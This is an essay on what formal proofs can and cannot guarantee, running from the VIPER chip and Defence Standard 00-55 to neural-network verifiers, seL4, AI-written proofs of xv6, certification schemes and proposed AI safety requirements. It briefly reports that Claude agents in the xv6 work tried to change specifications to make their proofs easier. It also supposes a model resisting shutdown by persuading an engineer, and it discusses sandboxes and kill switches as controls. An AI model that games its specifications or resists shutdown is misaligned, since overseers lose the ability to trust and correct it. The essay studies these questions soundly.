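At the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, John Cullyer led a team of three that designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. The team planned for proof from the start and kept the design very simple. VIPER had few instructions, didn't let outside signals interrupt a program in the usual way, and stopped if it detected an error in itself.

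The methods of the time could not directly prove that the detailed circuit did what it should. The team therefore described the chip at four levels and planned to prove that each level matched the one above it. MacKenzie (1996) explains how far they got in *Knowing Machines*.

| Level | What it describes | Evidence that it matches the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A | What each instruction should do | This is the specification |
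| B | The steps in carrying out each instruction | A complete formal proof that B matches A |
| C | The chip's main components and their connections | An unfinished formal proof that C matches A |
| D | The logic gates, in enough detail to make the chip | Simulation and case-by-case checks that D matches C |

Cullyer had spent three weeks proving the link between levels A and B with pencil and paper. Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge University, then spent six months producing a version with more than a million steps, each made explicit by a computer. She went on to level C, built a partial proof of more than seven million steps, and by May 1988 had concluded that finishing it would take much more work.

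The completed proof showed less than it might seem to. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn points out that both descriptions of the chip compared in the proof used the same expression for its arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what the unit did. A chip that added incorrectly could have passed. The specification also left out what should happen when an operator reset the chip, or when the memory failed and the chip timed out.

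Cohn found minor errors in the descriptions at levels A and B. The manufactured chips did not seem to have them, which suggested that the manufacturers had worked from different documents. If so, the proof was about a slightly different design from the one people could buy. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines while turning a diagram of the chip into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version. She noticed the mistake only later, and not through any systematic check.

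Meanwhile, companies were selling VIPER. Charter Technologies, a small English firm that licensed the technology, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Other promotional material went further and described the gate-level design as proven. Cohn replied that, as far as she knew, nobody had produced a formal proof at or near that level. She warned that such claims could have "catastrophic results" if people took them to mean the design could not fail.

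NASA commissioned a second opinion from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt of Computational Logic, a Texas company. They accepted only Cohn's proof linking A and B as formal, and called the chip "intensively simulated and informally checked". Their company had some interest in finding fault because it was developing a proved microprocessor of its own. But bias is a less convincing explanation given that Cullyer, who had by then left the laboratory, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

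The criticism reached customers slowly. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a *Computer Weekly* report that Teknis, an Australian company, was threatening legal action after spending 18 months using VIPER in an A$12 million project to control railway signals and crossings. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, about a year after she delivered them to the ministry's laboratory. The ministry told the newspaper that the dispute was about the interpretation of words.

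In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for misrepresentation. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that the demand for proofs about computers would lead to a court ruling on what a proof is. This nearly happened, but Charter went bankrupt before the hearing. MacKenzie notes that the ministry might have had a respectable argument, because mathematicians accept most of their own proofs without spelling out every logical step. That argument would have been weaker for level D, where the evidence included simulations and Brock and Hunt doubted that the checks covered every case.

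In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that there was debate "among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved (Hansard, 1991). He said the ministry's staff had verified it by the best methods available and had found no errors in the design. MacKenzie agrees that nobody had found a bug in the chips, and that VIPER had received an unprecedented amount of checking. It may well have been the safest microprocessor on the market. The companies could have advertised that honestly, though it would have been less impressive than a claim of proof.

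VIPER might have failed commercially even with a better proof. The chip was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. Government policy also prevented the ministry from making its own contractors use it.

### Defence Standard 00-55

The ministry could, however, tell contractors how to write software. In April 1991, three months after Charter sued, it issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, on buying safety-critical software for defence equipment. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) says the standard "mandates the use of formal methods", meaning mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. MacKenzie describes it more cautiously, since it allowed exceptions and included many other measures.

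In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would determine how far the new standard would make formal methods mandatory (Hansard (1989)). Later that month, he explained that the ministry had started writing its own standard because no adequate one existed. According to Hansard, an MP asked whether companies would also have to follow an international standard then in preparation, a reasonable worry for companies with both military and civilian customers. The international work led to IEC 61508, which recommends formal methods but does not require them.

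*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) calls the release of the 1989 draft controversial and describes how the standard became a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of British software engineers. The usual objections were that few engineers had the training, that the tools were immature, and that nobody knew what the work would cost on a large project. The first Darlington verification partly supported all three objections. Supporters could reply that companies would never train people or buy tools until a large customer required it.

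Some companies did try to comply. Engineers first tried to meet every requirement of the interim standard with SHOLIS, a computer that advises a ship's crew on whether helicopters can operate safely. It was a sensible place to start because the limits for wind and the ship's movement are already numbers, so engineers can state them precisely.

In August 1997, the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim version with *Def Stan 00-55* (1997). The new title refers to "safety related" instead of "safety critical" software, which also covers systems whose failure would be less serious. The new version kept formal methods but let developers adapt the requirements for less critical software.

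In April 2005 the ministry declared the standard obsolete. It expected a companion standard, 00-56, which relied on safety cases, to fill the gap. But useful guidance on software "proved elusive despite a number of attempts", according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014). The obsolete standard remained one of the ministry's most downloaded, and the ministry eventually decided to reissue it. Contractors may have disliked being told which methods to use, but at least some seem to have missed having instructions.

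People who lived through this period disagree about how well formal methods did. Peter Amey of Praxis Critical Systems, a company that sold formal tools, argued that they had been largely beneficial where companies adopted them (Amey, 2004, *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*). Clayton, reviewing *Mechanizing Proof* in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, read the book as the story of how program verification came "to promise so much and deliver so little". They could both be right, because Amey was talking about the projects that used these methods, and there were few of them.

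### Why Darlington's demand lasted

| Case | Who wrote the detailed specification | Who checked the work | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, A1 | The developer, to fit a government policy | Government evaluators | Few products met it, and the Common Criteria replaced the scheme |
| Darlington | Ontario Hydro's engineers | Separate teams of engineers, then the regulator | It continued into the rewrite, with better tools |
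| VIPER | The chip's designers | Cohn, then Brock and Hunt | Nobody had required a proof |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | The developer of each system | Independent assessors and the ministry | The ministry withdrew the standard in 2005 and later decided to reissue it |

Darlington's regulator could keep a finished power station idle, and the station was worth far more than the cost of verification. The regulator was also asking about two fairly small programs that would do the same job for decades. An A1 developer, by contrast, had to pay for the proof before knowing whether it would bring extra sales, and a new model of computer could make the result out of date. The Orange Book's definitions were much clearer than anything Darlington's regulator had at the beginning, but they could not make companies want to sell A1 products.

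In all four cases, the people who wrote the detailed specification were the ones whose work would be judged against it. This was hard to avoid, because they understood the system best. At Darlington, separate teams wrote the tables for the requirements and the code, which could expose a mistake in either one, but not one in the original requirements document. Kelly complained that the project paid too little attention to what the requirements were for.

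VIPER had unusually good outside checking, partly because its designers published the design. Cohn found the gaps in the proof within a couple of years, but nobody was responsible for telling the companies to change their advertisements. She recommended that anyone who calls a system "verified" should state how detailed the verified description is, which features the proof leaves out, and what the proof assumes. A regulator could print this information on a certificate, which in VIPER's case would have had to state that the proof did not cover the chip's arithmetic.

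## What can be proved about AI systems today?

Cohn never finished proving that VIPER met its specification, even though people had designed the chip part by part. In a neural network, training rather than a designer sets the internal numbers, called parameters, and no document states what each one is for. Researchers can still prove some things about small networks, and much more about the ordinary software around a large one.

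### Small neural networks

Suppose a network with two neurons reads how far a car has drifted from the middle of its lane, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right), and outputs how hard to steer back. The first neuron outputs the size of any drift to the right and zero otherwise, and the second does the same for drift to the left. The network adds the two outputs, and its engineers want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

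Trying a thousand drifts would not prove this, because there are infinitely many. Bound propagation carries the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The crudest version records only the lowest and highest value each neuron can output. Both neurons here range from 0 to 1, so the total is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose, because the total could reach 2 only if the car were on both sides of the lane at once.

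A better version also records how each neuron depends on the input. If the drift is x, the first neuron's output never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and the second's never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, so the total cannot exceed 1, which proves the property.

In larger networks the straight lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. In this example, it could treat drift to the left and drift to the right separately. On each side, one neuron is off and the other outputs the size of the drift, so the bounds are exact. Two neurons that can each be on or off give at most four cases, but 300 neurons could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical verifier therefore needs bounds tight enough to rule out huge groups of cases at once.

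Thirteen tools took part in the latest annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The problems included these:

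| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft, to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice is suitable across whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Planning for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | When demand shifts a little, the plan does not exceed limits such as line capacity by more than a set amount |
| Filter for messages to a chatbot | 4,000 | The filter classifies rewordings of a sentence correctly |
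| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label on a photo stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all of the pixels change slightly |

Most of the problems concern small changes to one example. A proof that a network still recognises a particular photo of a dog after slight changes gives no guarantee about any other photo. The aircraft networks are an exception because they have only five inputs, so a verifier can cover whole ranges of input values.

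The largest of these networks is still tiny by current standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are also harder to verify because they contain more complicated arithmetic. To make verification feasible, the vision transformer problems use networks shrunk to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced. These networks labelled only about 60% of photos correctly.

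Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way to sort small photos into ten categories. It classified about 83.5% of photos correctly, and for 66% of photos the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer would stay correct when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57% of photos correctly, and provably so for 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these photos correctly.

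The chatbot filter comes closest to the systems that worry regulators. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. A large language model turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The proof covers only the small network. The filter could miss an oddly worded question if the language model turns it into numbers outside the range the proof covers.

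The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. These tools are large programs, unlike proof checkers. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a "proved" result has to trust the tool.

### How well a model performs

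Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, shortened proofs by using knowledge of why a network works, which bound propagation doesn't use. They proved lower limits on how often single-layer transformers correctly picked the largest number in a short list, which was the models' only task.

Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof about it. Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. A brute-force proof would require running it on all 16.8 million possible lists and counting the correct answers. Now suppose researchers discover that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. They could check that every number attracts enough extra attention over every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If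 both checks succeed by a wide enough margin, the model must be right on every list.

An explanation of a real model leaves out many small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer at once. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of the resulting errors as a key obstacle. They also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

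*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more accurate explanation should lead to a shorter proof and a tighter limit. That could be very useful to researchers but less useful to a regulator, because the proof gives an average accuracy over a stated set of inputs. A model with a proven accuracy of 99% could still fail whenever an attacker chose the input.

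### What seL4 cost

The strongest proofs today are about ordinary software that a model runs on or has to go through, such as the shopping agent's payment program. The usual benchmark for the cost of such proofs is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers carefully describe the assumptions behind its proofs.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, finished its first proof in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics* page, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, but the group thought it could repeat the work in less than 10 because much of the original time had gone into inventing tools.

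Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, put the cost at $6 million. They also record about 150 mistakes in the specification, roughly as many as in the code. The proof exposed these mistakes because the code and the specification did not match.

Later proofs show that seL4 isolates programs from one another. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) explain that one program cannot change another's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its secrets. If the shopping company ran its agent and its payment program separately on seL4, the agent could not reset the day's total in the payment program's memory, however capable it was.

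Such proofs may soon help companies sell software in Europe. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products and will apply in full from December 2027. A product that follows an official standard under the Act is presumed to comply. June Andronick, who runs the seL4 Foundation and a company that sells verification, proposed adding formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems, and the drafters accepted. Companies will be able to use formal verification to show that code is correct and protects data from tampering and disclosure. Under the earlier draft, a company with a proved kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

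### Proofs written by AI

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, wrote that the breadth and depth of seL4's verification were still unrivalled. A project at MIT now rivals that verification in some respects and took far less work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the use of Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching.

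| | seL4 in 2009 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated about 330,000 |
| Labour | About 25 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |
| What the proof trusts | The compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware | Mainly a model of the hardware |

The entry on the seL4 proof's assumptions comes from *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided having to trust the compiler by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled program. Human engineers would have been reluctant to do this, because any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the program and breaks proofs. The agents repaired the proofs after 26 such updates, typically in about 35 minutes each. This removes one of the problems developers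 faced under the Orange Book, when a new model of computer could make years of work obsolete.

If both researchers had worked full-time for 102 days, they would have spent about seven person-months. The first seL4 proof took roughly 45 times as much effort, and the seL4 team expected a second attempt to take up to 18 times as much. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000. But the researchers were very experienced. They planned the proof's structure in detail, typed 160,000 words of instructions, and had to stop agents from changing specifications to make the proofs easier.

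The proof revealed ten bugs in the kernel. It also covers a sandbox in which users can run any program, including an AI agent. The program can print anything, but it cannot corrupt the kernel or change files, except through files that were already open when it started. This holds without any analysis of the program. The theorem does not rule out information leaks between programs or guarantee that the system will ever respond to a command.

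Other projects report savings of a similar size. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software, including encryption programs. A tool checked 49,280 proof obligations, and supervising the work cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, however, the proofs showed only that it would not crash or have similar errors while running. Ordinary tests and human reviewers caught some other defects that the tool missed.

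*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one researcher directed agents for five weeks to build and verify a chain of components, from an application down to a processor design that was sent for manufacture. A proof checker checked the proofs, so no person reviewed them, and the researcher focused on the statements being proved.

Benchmarks measure how often agents succeed with less human guidance. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) reported that an AI prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%) from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. For *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs had models translate 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and prove that the translations were faithful. The models completed 97% on their own and finished the rest after people had solved six very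 hard ones. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken people nearly three years.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Vero*. They gave agents 43 software projects with finished specifications and 90 minutes for each to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove were typically about the program as a whole and depended on facts that had to hold in many places at once. A company that needed a complete proof for a permit would not have had one for the other 16 projects. These models date from mid-2026, so newer ones probably do better.

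### Extending a proof to the world

A proof about a kernel covers only what happens inside the computer. The design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is meant to extend beyond it by combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a programme to build it at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

One suggested use of formal assurance is in balancing an electricity grid. Suppose an AI system decides when the grid's batteries charge. AI tools first help engineers write a world model of how demand, wind and equipment can behave, using ranges or probabilities where exact values are unknown. They then write a specification, for example that the chance of overloading any line within a year is below one in 10,000. Finally, an AI prover searches for a proof that the battery system meets this limit from every starting condition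 the model allows, and a small proof checker confirms it. A "gatekeeper" lets the system act only within the limits that the proof covers.

The specification can refer only to things in the world model. If the model contains power lines but no hospitals, the specification cannot require that hospitals keep their electricity. The grid networks in the verification competition are a small example of the whole arrangement. Their proposers attached the power-flow equations to the networks, so the verifier could check the physical consequences of the networks' plans.

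Dalrymple wanted to show by the end of the programme that a system with such a guarantee could outperform existing operations in an area where full use would be worth billions of pounds. One part of the plan would develop the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs, another would try the method in industry, and the third was an £18 million laboratory to develop the machine learning.

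ARIA never funded the laboratory. It cancelled this part of the programme in what its *Safeguarded AI* page calls a "strategic pivot". In an interview published by ARIA (2025) that November, Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the competing teams. He now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, without a special laboratory. The AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest that he was largely right, at least about proofs of software.

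The programme put more effort into its tools instead. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and published a new version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says the programme is shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and will turn its tools into "open, usable infrastructure". So the tools exist, but they still need work before outsiders can easily use them.

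Cybersecurity and microelectronics are sensible places to start because they require little of the world model. A chip's designers have already specified what each part should do. Nobody has written a comparable description of a power grid that covers every storm and excavation accident, and a hospital would be harder still to describe. The new plan is more likely to produce something useful soon, but success with chips would be weak evidence that the method works for hospitals.

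### Is the full design feasible?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that researchers should not expect strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. He thought that for the most serious threats, nobody had detailed enough models or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use them. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in a human body.

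Dalrymple answers that a model needs to cover only what matters for a particular task, can use ranges where people are uncertain, and should be open to inspection by experts. This is persuasive for the grid batteries, because engineers already plan grids using models they know are imperfect. It is much less persuasive for a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows in advance what will matter for its task.

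The xv6 project shows how easily a model can be wrong, even when people designed everything it describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official model of the processor they relied on, which could undo one processor core's change to the computer's memory map. They also found that xv6 failed to switch on a setting that the processor's specification requires. Nobody had noticed because everyone had tested xv6 on a simulator that switched the setting on by default. Attempting a proof exposed both problems, which is a reason to write models down. But a mistake in a model of human behaviour would be much harder to find, because there is no official specification to compare it with.

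An AI system that talks to people is particularly hard to reason about because it can affect the world through whatever they decide to do. Developers could make the system much easier to reason about by restricting its output, for example to charging schedules for batteries, but it would then be useless as a chatbot.

Another objection is that nobody can define harm mathematically. Dalrymple set out to give experts tools to describe the harms in their own fields, to challenge the claim that real-world safety is impossible to specify. This should work for overloaded power lines, but it does not help much with a model such as OpenAI's Astra, which finds security flaws. The same description of a flaw lets one customer repair a system and another break into it, so whether the description is harmful depends on what somebody later does with it.

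The size of the networks is another obstacle. Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. The Future of Life Institute hopes frontier models can be turned into ordinary code that does the same things, but no one has yet shown how. Supporters of the design have a better answer, to leave the large network unproved and verify a smaller system that limits what it can do. The work on seL4 and xv6 supports this approach. But Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warned in a keynote at the seL4 summit that each component may behave as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. An agent proven to use only one approved channel could still do serious damage through that channel.

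### What the strictest tier would require

Under RT3, the Future of Life Institute's strictest tier that still allows deployment, a developer must prove four properties. Current methods could prove parts of these properties for a frontier model.

| Requirement | What a developer could prove now | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A small kernel keeps programs apart, and selected encryption and access-control code meets its specification | The security of the other software in a data centre, and the model's resistance to deceptive instructions |
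| A kill switch that nobody can remove | The switch's software obeys only authorised commands, and the model cannot alter it | That nobody bypasses the switch physically or runs a copy of the model elsewhere |
| Controllability | A model in a verified sandbox has no way to block a shutdown through the sandbox's software | That the model never resists by other means, such as persuading an engineer to leave it running |
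| Robustness to malicious use | A small filter gives the right answer for specified ranges of inputs | That the model never helps someone cause harm |

The kill switch also has to work when somebody uses it, but the xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever respond. Engineers could avoid this problem by using a simple circuit that cuts the power unless it has received fresh permission within the last minute. They would then need to prove only that the power never stays on without recent permission. This is much like proving that the shopping agent never exceeds its cap. The proof would still assume that the circuit's clock and relay work.

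A developer could therefore produce much of the evidence for a kill switch, and some of the evidence for cybersecurity, in months. However much it spent, it could not currently prove that a frontier model will never resist being turned off or that the model is robust to malicious use in general. RT3 requires all four properties, so no frontier model could get a permit today unless regulators accepted much narrower specifications.

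## Would developers weaken what they have to prove?

A developer that couldn't prove its model was robust to malicious use might prove something weaker and call it robustness. For instance, it might prove that a filter blocks every message on a fixed list of dangerous requests. If the regulator accepted this as robustness, the developer would get the same permit as one that had proved something much harder.

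### The harm a proof leaves out

Let S mean that the specification holds and H that a particular harm happens. The harm can happen while the specification fails or while it holds, so:

P(H) = P(H and not S) + P(H and S)

The chance that the specification fails and the harm happens can't exceed the chance that the specification fails. The chance that the specification holds and the harm happens can't exceed the chance of harm given that it holds, which is the residual risk. Therefore:

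P(H) ≤ P(not S) + P(H given S)

A proof reduces P(not S), all the way to zero if its assumptions are true. It does nothing to P(H given S).

Suppose the shopping company wants to prevent bad days, on which the agent overspends, pays a fraudster or buys something dangerous. One option is a broad specification: no more than $200 leaves any of the customer's accounts in a day, every seller is on an approved list, and no product is under recall. That is too much to prove, but 3,000 trial days of the whole product without a violation would put the daily chance of a violation at about 0.001 or less. Some bad days would still meet the specification, for example when an approved seller ships a faulty heater that nobody has recalled yet. Suppose the chance of such a day is also 0.001.

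The company could instead prove that the payment program obeys the $200 cap. It would then count fraudsters, recalled heaters and the card saved in the browser as residual risk, at perhaps 0.01.

| | Broad specification, tested | Narrow specification, proved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the specification fails | At most 0.001 | 0 |
| Chance of harm when it holds | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total chance of harm per day | At most 0.002 | 0.01 |

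With 100,000 customers, the tested agent would give at most 200 of them a bad day each day, and the proved agent would give 1,000 of them one. A rule that graded only the proof would still give the more dangerous agent the higher grade.

The numbers are invented, but any weakening has the same effect. When a company weakens a specification, the chance of violating it cannot rise, and any harm that only the stricter version ruled out becomes residual risk. At the extreme, a company could specify that the payment program sends either some money or none. Every program meets that specification, the proof takes one line, and all of the risk is residual.

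Engineers with a deadline may drop a clause from the specification because they can't prove it, without meaning to deceive anyone. A company that had to pay for any harm its system caused would have a reason to put the clause back, but Aguirre's proposal would lift strict liability from developers whose systems are provably safe. If regulators accepted a weak specification as proof of safety, the company would get its permit and lose much of its financial reason to write a stronger specification.

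### Windows 2000 and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, lets vendors choose the claims that evaluators check. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the parts of the product to examine, what those parts must do, and what the evaluators may assume about the users and surroundings. A government or a group of customers can write a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product, and a vendor can base its target on that. The evaluators award an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) for how rigorously they checked the product against its target.

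| Level | Evidence, in outline |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Evaluators test the product's functions |
| EAL2 | The developer also supplies basic design information and its own test results |
| EAL3 | The developer tests more thoroughly and controls how its staff change the product |
| EAL4 | Evaluators also review the detailed design and some of the code |
| EAL5 | The developer describes the design in a semi-formal notation |
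| EAL6 | The developer gives more rigorous evidence that the design is sound, and evaluators attack with more skill |
| EAL7 | The developer specifies the design formally and proves that it matches the security requirements |

Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that a customer learns nothing useful from an assurance level alone. If a customer needs software that paints the screen black, a program that very reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4. The paper was about Windows 2000, which earned its EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

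Microsoft's target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. That profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only accidental or casual attempts to break in. It applies to a network only if one organisation manages all of it under the same rules, as TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) noted when later versions of Windows earned certificates. Shapiro therefore advised customers not to connect the computer to the internet, use email, or install software unless they trusted its developer completely, but most people who bought Windows wanted to do all three.

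In Shapiro's view, evaluating Windows at a higher, more rigorous level against the same profile would only have made people surer that it met an inadequate set of requirements.

He overstated part of his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Jim (2002), a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, quoted the official description, which includes "a subset of the implementation" and an independent search for vulnerabilities. According to its own text, the profile also suited environments with a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, attributed that word to mild "grade inflation" by people who feared that customers would think assurance impossibly difficult.

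The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the profile, and Shapiro acknowledged that it was the most complete standard profile for operating systems, so Microsoft had not passed over a harder one. The Windows case is therefore better evidence that governments can write weak specifications than that companies write them.

The evidence about companies comes mostly from other vendors. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* says vendors typically submitted a narrow part of a product to speed up the evaluation, then advertised the high assurance level without mentioning how little of the product it covered. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* adds that differing requirements made products very hard to compare. Both companies sell security products and may be inclined to criticise old certificates, but the behaviour they describe is what the arithmetic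 would predict.

### How the certificate schemes responded

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA programme that runs the American scheme, gradually took the choice away from vendors. In 2008 it still accepted products that met either a government profile or EAL4 (NIAP, 2008). From 2013, according to Black Box, it no longer accepted evaluations based on levels. A product must now match an approved profile under a rule called exact conformance, set out in Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021). The vendor can't leave out the profile's mandatory requirements or add others.

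This makes it much harder to hide a narrow security target behind a high assurance level, but it also removes the grades, so a vendor with a formal proof now gets the same American certificate as a competitor with ordinary tests. The scheme also needs a profile for each kind of product. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, explained that profiles had not caught on because they were optional and took independent groups a lot of time and effort. NIAP could make them compulsory, but somebody still has to write them, and a new kind of product may have to wait for one.

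NIAP tightened its rules again in February 2025, presumably because it still worried that a profile could leave out what customers cared about most. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* explains that every profile must now cover "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Under a rule like that, the shopping company could not get a certificate for its payment program alone, because customers buy the product to do their shopping.

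The European Union kept grades but changed what they measure. Under the European Commission's regulation for its Common Criteria scheme, the grade depends on how rigorous the vulnerability analysis is. The analysis has five steps, and at the higher ones evaluators attack the product as more skilled intruders would. Steps 1 and 2 earn a "substantial" certificate, and steps 3 to 5 earn a "high" one. The old levels can still appear on a certificate, but QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* explains that the vulnerability step always appears.

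Attacks can expose faults that nobody thought to mention in the design documents. But evaluators judge the product against its security target, so a vendor that left an important component out of that target could avoid having to defend it. Vendors have a reason to do this because, according to QIMA, either grade gives a product a presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.

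### Mistakes that nobody made on purpose

Researchers with no permit at stake also write specifications that miss something. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems built for research and backed by machine-checked proofs. Such systems run on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes.

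| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |

Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice. IronFleet's code correctly ignored the second copy, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off that protection, and the altered program still passed verification. If the shopping company had used the altered program to process payments, a single request for $60 could have cost the customer $120.

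IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug. They knew about the gap, but their definition of the property they proved did not include handling each request only once, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a specification is too weak even when they agree on what it contains.

Chapar's specification had a simpler mistake. A test program was meant to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it confirmed that the post existed and then immediately checked the same thing again, so the second check could never fail.

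Neither specification error made the original systems misbehave, but false assumptions did. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and others lost data or returned wrong answers. These bugs raise P(not S) in the inequality, because a proof brings P(not S) to zero only if its assumptions hold.

The proofs worked where they applied. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay consistent. Users of four unproved systems had reported 12 such mistakes in a single year, but those systems were larger and had many more users. A proved component can fail only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the tool contains a matching one that hides it. A company that chooses its specification to suit its code makes such a match much more likely.

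Wi-Fi had a weakness that two separate proofs did not rule out. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), researchers had proved that the exchange kept the key secret and that the encryption was secure. Apart from guessing passwords, nobody had found an attack in more than a decade.

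Vanhoef found one by combining the two parts. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. If the router gets no reply, it resends that message, and the phone reinstalls the same key. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. An attacker who blocks the phone's reply can force the repetition and use it to decrypt some of the traffic.

The attack doesn't reveal the key, so the theorem about its secrecy is still true. The proof's model left out when a device installs the key. Other researchers later built a model that included this, reproduced the attack in it, and proved that certain countermeasures were sufficient. The new proof was valuable because Vanhoef and a colleague had by then found ways around some of their own earlier fixes.

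### When AI systems write specifications

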